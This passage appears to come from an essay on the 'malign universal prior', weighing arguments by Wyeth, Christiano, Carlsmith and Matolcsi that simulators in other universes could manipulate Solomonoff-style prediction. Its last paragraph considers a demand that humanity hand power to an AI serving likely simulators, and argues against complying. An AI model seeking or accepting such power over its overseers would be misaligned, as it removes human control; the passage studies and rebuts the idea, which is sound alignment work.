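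According to Wyeth, the manipulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and that life would need to have a great deal of computing power and care very much about influencing other universes. He used to reject the argument and now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw, but he still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

The choice of prior is a premise, and so is the choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) mentions the usual response that different versions of the universal prior converge as data accumulate. Such convergence is little help against manipulators, because a method can be accurate in the long run and still be wrong about the one decision that matters.

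The result may even be a reason to reject the prior. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano expects indirect explanations of what we see to dominate under the usual universal priors, but he treats the direct explanation as the one we really believe. Wyeth argues that the universal prior makes it surprising that the data belong to a thinking being at all, and manipulators who care about thinking beings then seem to explain it. He compares this to arguing that, since I could have been a rock, a thinking creator must have wanted me to exist. Someone who already knows that only thinking beings ask such questions has much less to explain.

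Even if simulators have a large share of the prior, very little of that share may support a particular demand, just as TOM could be a copy without being under threat. Any claim about how many simulators punish people, and for which acts, needs its own evidence, which neither Christiano nor Carlsmith claims to supply. Carlsmith's principle may even count against a particular threat, because a world whose simulators punish refusal can be structurally similar to one whose simulators punish obedience, and the two would then deserve comparable priors.

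Matolcsi suggests that nearly all simulators might share the demand that we hand power to an AI that estimates the values of likely simulators and serves them, since they would benefit from this whatever they want. That would be a reason to expect their influence to add up instead of cancelling out. But only people who control a civilisation's future could meet the demand, and by Matolcsi's reasoning they should refuse to hand over everything, because they would lose the most if nobody was simulating them.
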